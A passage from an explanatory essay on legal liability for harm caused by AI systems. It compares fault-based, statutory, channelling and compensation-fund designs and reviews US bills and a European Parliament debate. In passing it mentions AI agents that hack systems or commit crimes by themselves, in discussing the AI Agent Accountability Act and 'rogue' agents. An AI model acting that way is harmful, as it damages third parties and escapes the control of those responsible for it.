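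The paper would scale each party's responsibility to what it knew or should have known, and to how specifically it intended the kind of output that caused the harm. These measures can conflict. The developer of a general-purpose model intends any particular kind of output less specifically than the vendor of a dosing assistant does, so it might bear a small share of the blame for the unit error even if it knew about the error and could have corrected it most easily. Control and knowledge seem better measures. They would make the developer responsible for failings it could have corrected or disclosed, and the vendor responsible for testing on kidney patients.

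Developers can also object that the deployer chooses the setting in which the harm occurs. This objection is strong if the clinic leaves doctors no time to check drafts, but weak if the model makes the same mistake in every setting. A duty that scales with the developer's knowledge can also grow after release. Brown argues that firms need ways to report problems up the supply chain to the supplier best placed to correct them. Once the vendor has reported the unit error, the developer can no longer claim it did not know.

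Open-source developers have a stronger objection. A volunteer who publishes a model cannot recall the copies or insure against everything people might do with them, so volunteers could publish less if they risked being sued. An exemption for non-commercial work, like the one in the Directive, answers most of this objection, though it should not cover companies that give models away for business reasons. A vendor that has downloaded the model can test and retrain its own copy, which justifies giving it more responsibility than a vendor that can only send queries to the developer's server.

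More defendants also mean more lawyers and experts. Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up contaminated land, can make many past owners and users of a site pay, and they often fight over their shares. Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of RAND found in 1992 that transaction costs, mostly legal, made up 88% of what the insurers they studied spent on Superfund claims. For large industrial firms, the figure was 21%. The law can spare the patient much of this by letting them claim full compensation from one firm. The firms may still spend heavily on arguing over their shares afterwards, and their customers will probably bear some of the cost.

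### Four designs

Legislators and academics have proposed several ways to reach further up the chain, some of them borrowed from other industries:

| Design | Who pays the harmed party | What the harmed party must prove | Contributors it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault liability with easier proof | Any firm at fault | A breach of duty that probably influenced the output, and a loss caused by the output | Careful firms, and suppliers with no relevant duty |
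| Statutory duties | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Usually a defect, careless design or inadequate warning | Data and labour suppliers |
| Channelling | One named party or its insurer | A loss caused by the covered activity | Everyone else, unless the payer has recourse |
| Compensation fund | The firms that pay into the fund | A loss that the fund covers | Firms outside the fund |

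**Fault liability with easier proof.** The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would still have required a claimant to prove that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the loss. If the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the loss, the court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. A claimant could also have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system before suing.

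The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as one example. A rejected applicant could have tried to show that the vendor broke the AI Act by training its system on poor data, without having to prove exactly how the data changed the score. National law would still have decided whether lost wages counted as damage. The disclosure rule covered only providers and users of high-risk systems, so it would not have let the applicant demand the model developer's tests.

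**Statutory duties for developers and deployers.** The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, which could help the rejected applicant. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The labelling firm would probably remain out of reach, because it neither designs nor modifies the system.

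The Senate proposals of September 2026 are narrower. Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act concerns hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would not help the patient or the applicant. Its status in early October was unclear. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only a plan to do so.

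Other senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power might prevent accidents, but it would not by itself compensate anyone.

Representative Lori Trahan went further in October with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Targeted News Service described as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. Stanciuc reported that the draft would make a developer liable even if it had taken reasonable care. The patient would then not have to prove negligence, but the developer might argue that an assistant that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign is not an agent.

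All of these were still proposals in October. The Trump administration agrees that developers should pay for harm but argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that another law professor, Paul Ohm, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI, though he still recommended strict liability for developers.

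**Channelling claims to one party.** Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and similar laws, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to people injured in an accident, whether or not the operator was careless. Injured people do not have to find out which supplier's part failed, but the supplier is immune from their claims. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a Tokyo court dismissed a lawsuit against the makers of the reactors because Japanese law made the operator alone liable. The operator could not pay all the claims without government help.

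Britain has a milder version for self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer pays people injured while the vehicle drives itself, then may recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, also requires a named company to answer to regulators for how the vehicle drives. That company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.

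If the law channelled every claim in the clinic case to the vendor, the patient would be worse off than under the Product Liability Directive, because they could not sue the developer if the vendor ran out of money. Channelling claims to the developer would make payment more likely, but the developer would have to pay for the faulty kidney labels, which it had no part in. The British insurance model avoids both problems, but it depends on insurance being compulsory, as it is for drivers but not for AI vendors.

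**Shared liability and compensation funds.** *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes several models for cases where many firms contribute to one harm and nobody can separate their shares. One is Superfund, which the paper describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. In practice Superfund can be harsher, because a contributor may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves that the damage is divisible.

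Yet even Superfund does not make every supplier liable. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that Shell was not liable for contamination at a site where it had delivered pesticides, although it knew that some spilled during delivery. Shell had sold a useful product and had not intended to dispose of waste. A model developer could make a similar argument under an AI law worded like Superfund.

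Another model is the American vaccine injury programme, funded by an excise tax on each dose. It presumes that a vaccine caused listed injuries if they appear within a set time after vaccination. The paper notes that about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. In exchange, vaccine makers receive broad protection from lawsuits. The paper would use such a fund for AI to supplement fault-based liability, not replace it.

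A fund could pay the patient without anyone having to establish whether the model, the tool or the labels caused the overdose. A fund for AI in general would be harder to design, because a list of injuries that suits a dosing assistant would be useless for a hiring system. A fund can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose 1,000 dosing vendors each have a 1% chance of causing a €400,000 injury in a given year. On average, the fund would pay for ten injuries a year, or €4 million, which it could cover by charging each vendor €4,000. A vendor that spent €2,500 on a test that removed its risk would still owe €4,000, unless the fund charged safer vendors less.

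### The European Parliament debate

The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about AI liability in a debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that if a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative. She wanted a new liability act to also cover AI development and testing.

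Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. A week earlier, Jahangir noted, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly described the Act as sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, had also spoken of gaps in the law and criticised the Act's enforcement.

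The phone charger is an awkward example for van Sparrentak's case, because the Product Liability Directive covers exploding chargers and will also cover defective software. The case is stronger on testing. The Directive would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not put the models on the market and the victim was a company.

Kokalari has a reasonable case for waiting to see how well the AI Act prevents harm before adding more rules. But even perfect enforcement of the Act would not compensate the applicant for lost wages. Reviving the AI Liability Directive might help the applicant, but it would do less for people harmed by a developer that had broken no duty. Members who want AI companies to face the same liability as manufacturers would therefore need a different law.

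### Proposals to limit developers' liability

Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would reduce the liability of developers of the largest models for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Such a disaster could result, for example, from a biological weapon or a crime that a model commits by itself. A developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

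OpenAI supported the bill. Supporters of this approach argue that it rewards developers for disclosing their safety practices, and that a patchwork of state rules would burden companies without making anyone much safer. A developer also has some reason to fear that one criminal's misuse of its model could bankrupt it. But the bill would excuse ordinary carelessness in the cases where losses are largest and a smaller firm further down the chain is least able to pay. It would not affect the patient or the applicant, whose losses are far below its thresholds.

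Federal law could also limit liability by overriding state law (*pre-emption*). In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

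The case for pre-emption is that developers could follow one national standard instead of fifty. At the September hearing, several Republican senators gave a related warning that the United States must not fall behind China. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

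The draft would probably not affect ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI. It is more likely to affect California's ban on defendants blaming the AI. A developer could argue that the ban targets AI development, and a claimant could reply that it only limits what defendants may argue in court.

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws without reducing liability. Trahan published her strict liability proposal four months after the draft with Obernolte, and Congress could combine the two by replacing state AI laws with a stronger federal claim. If it passed only the ban on state laws, states would have less freedom to fill the gaps, and harmed parties would have no new federal claim.
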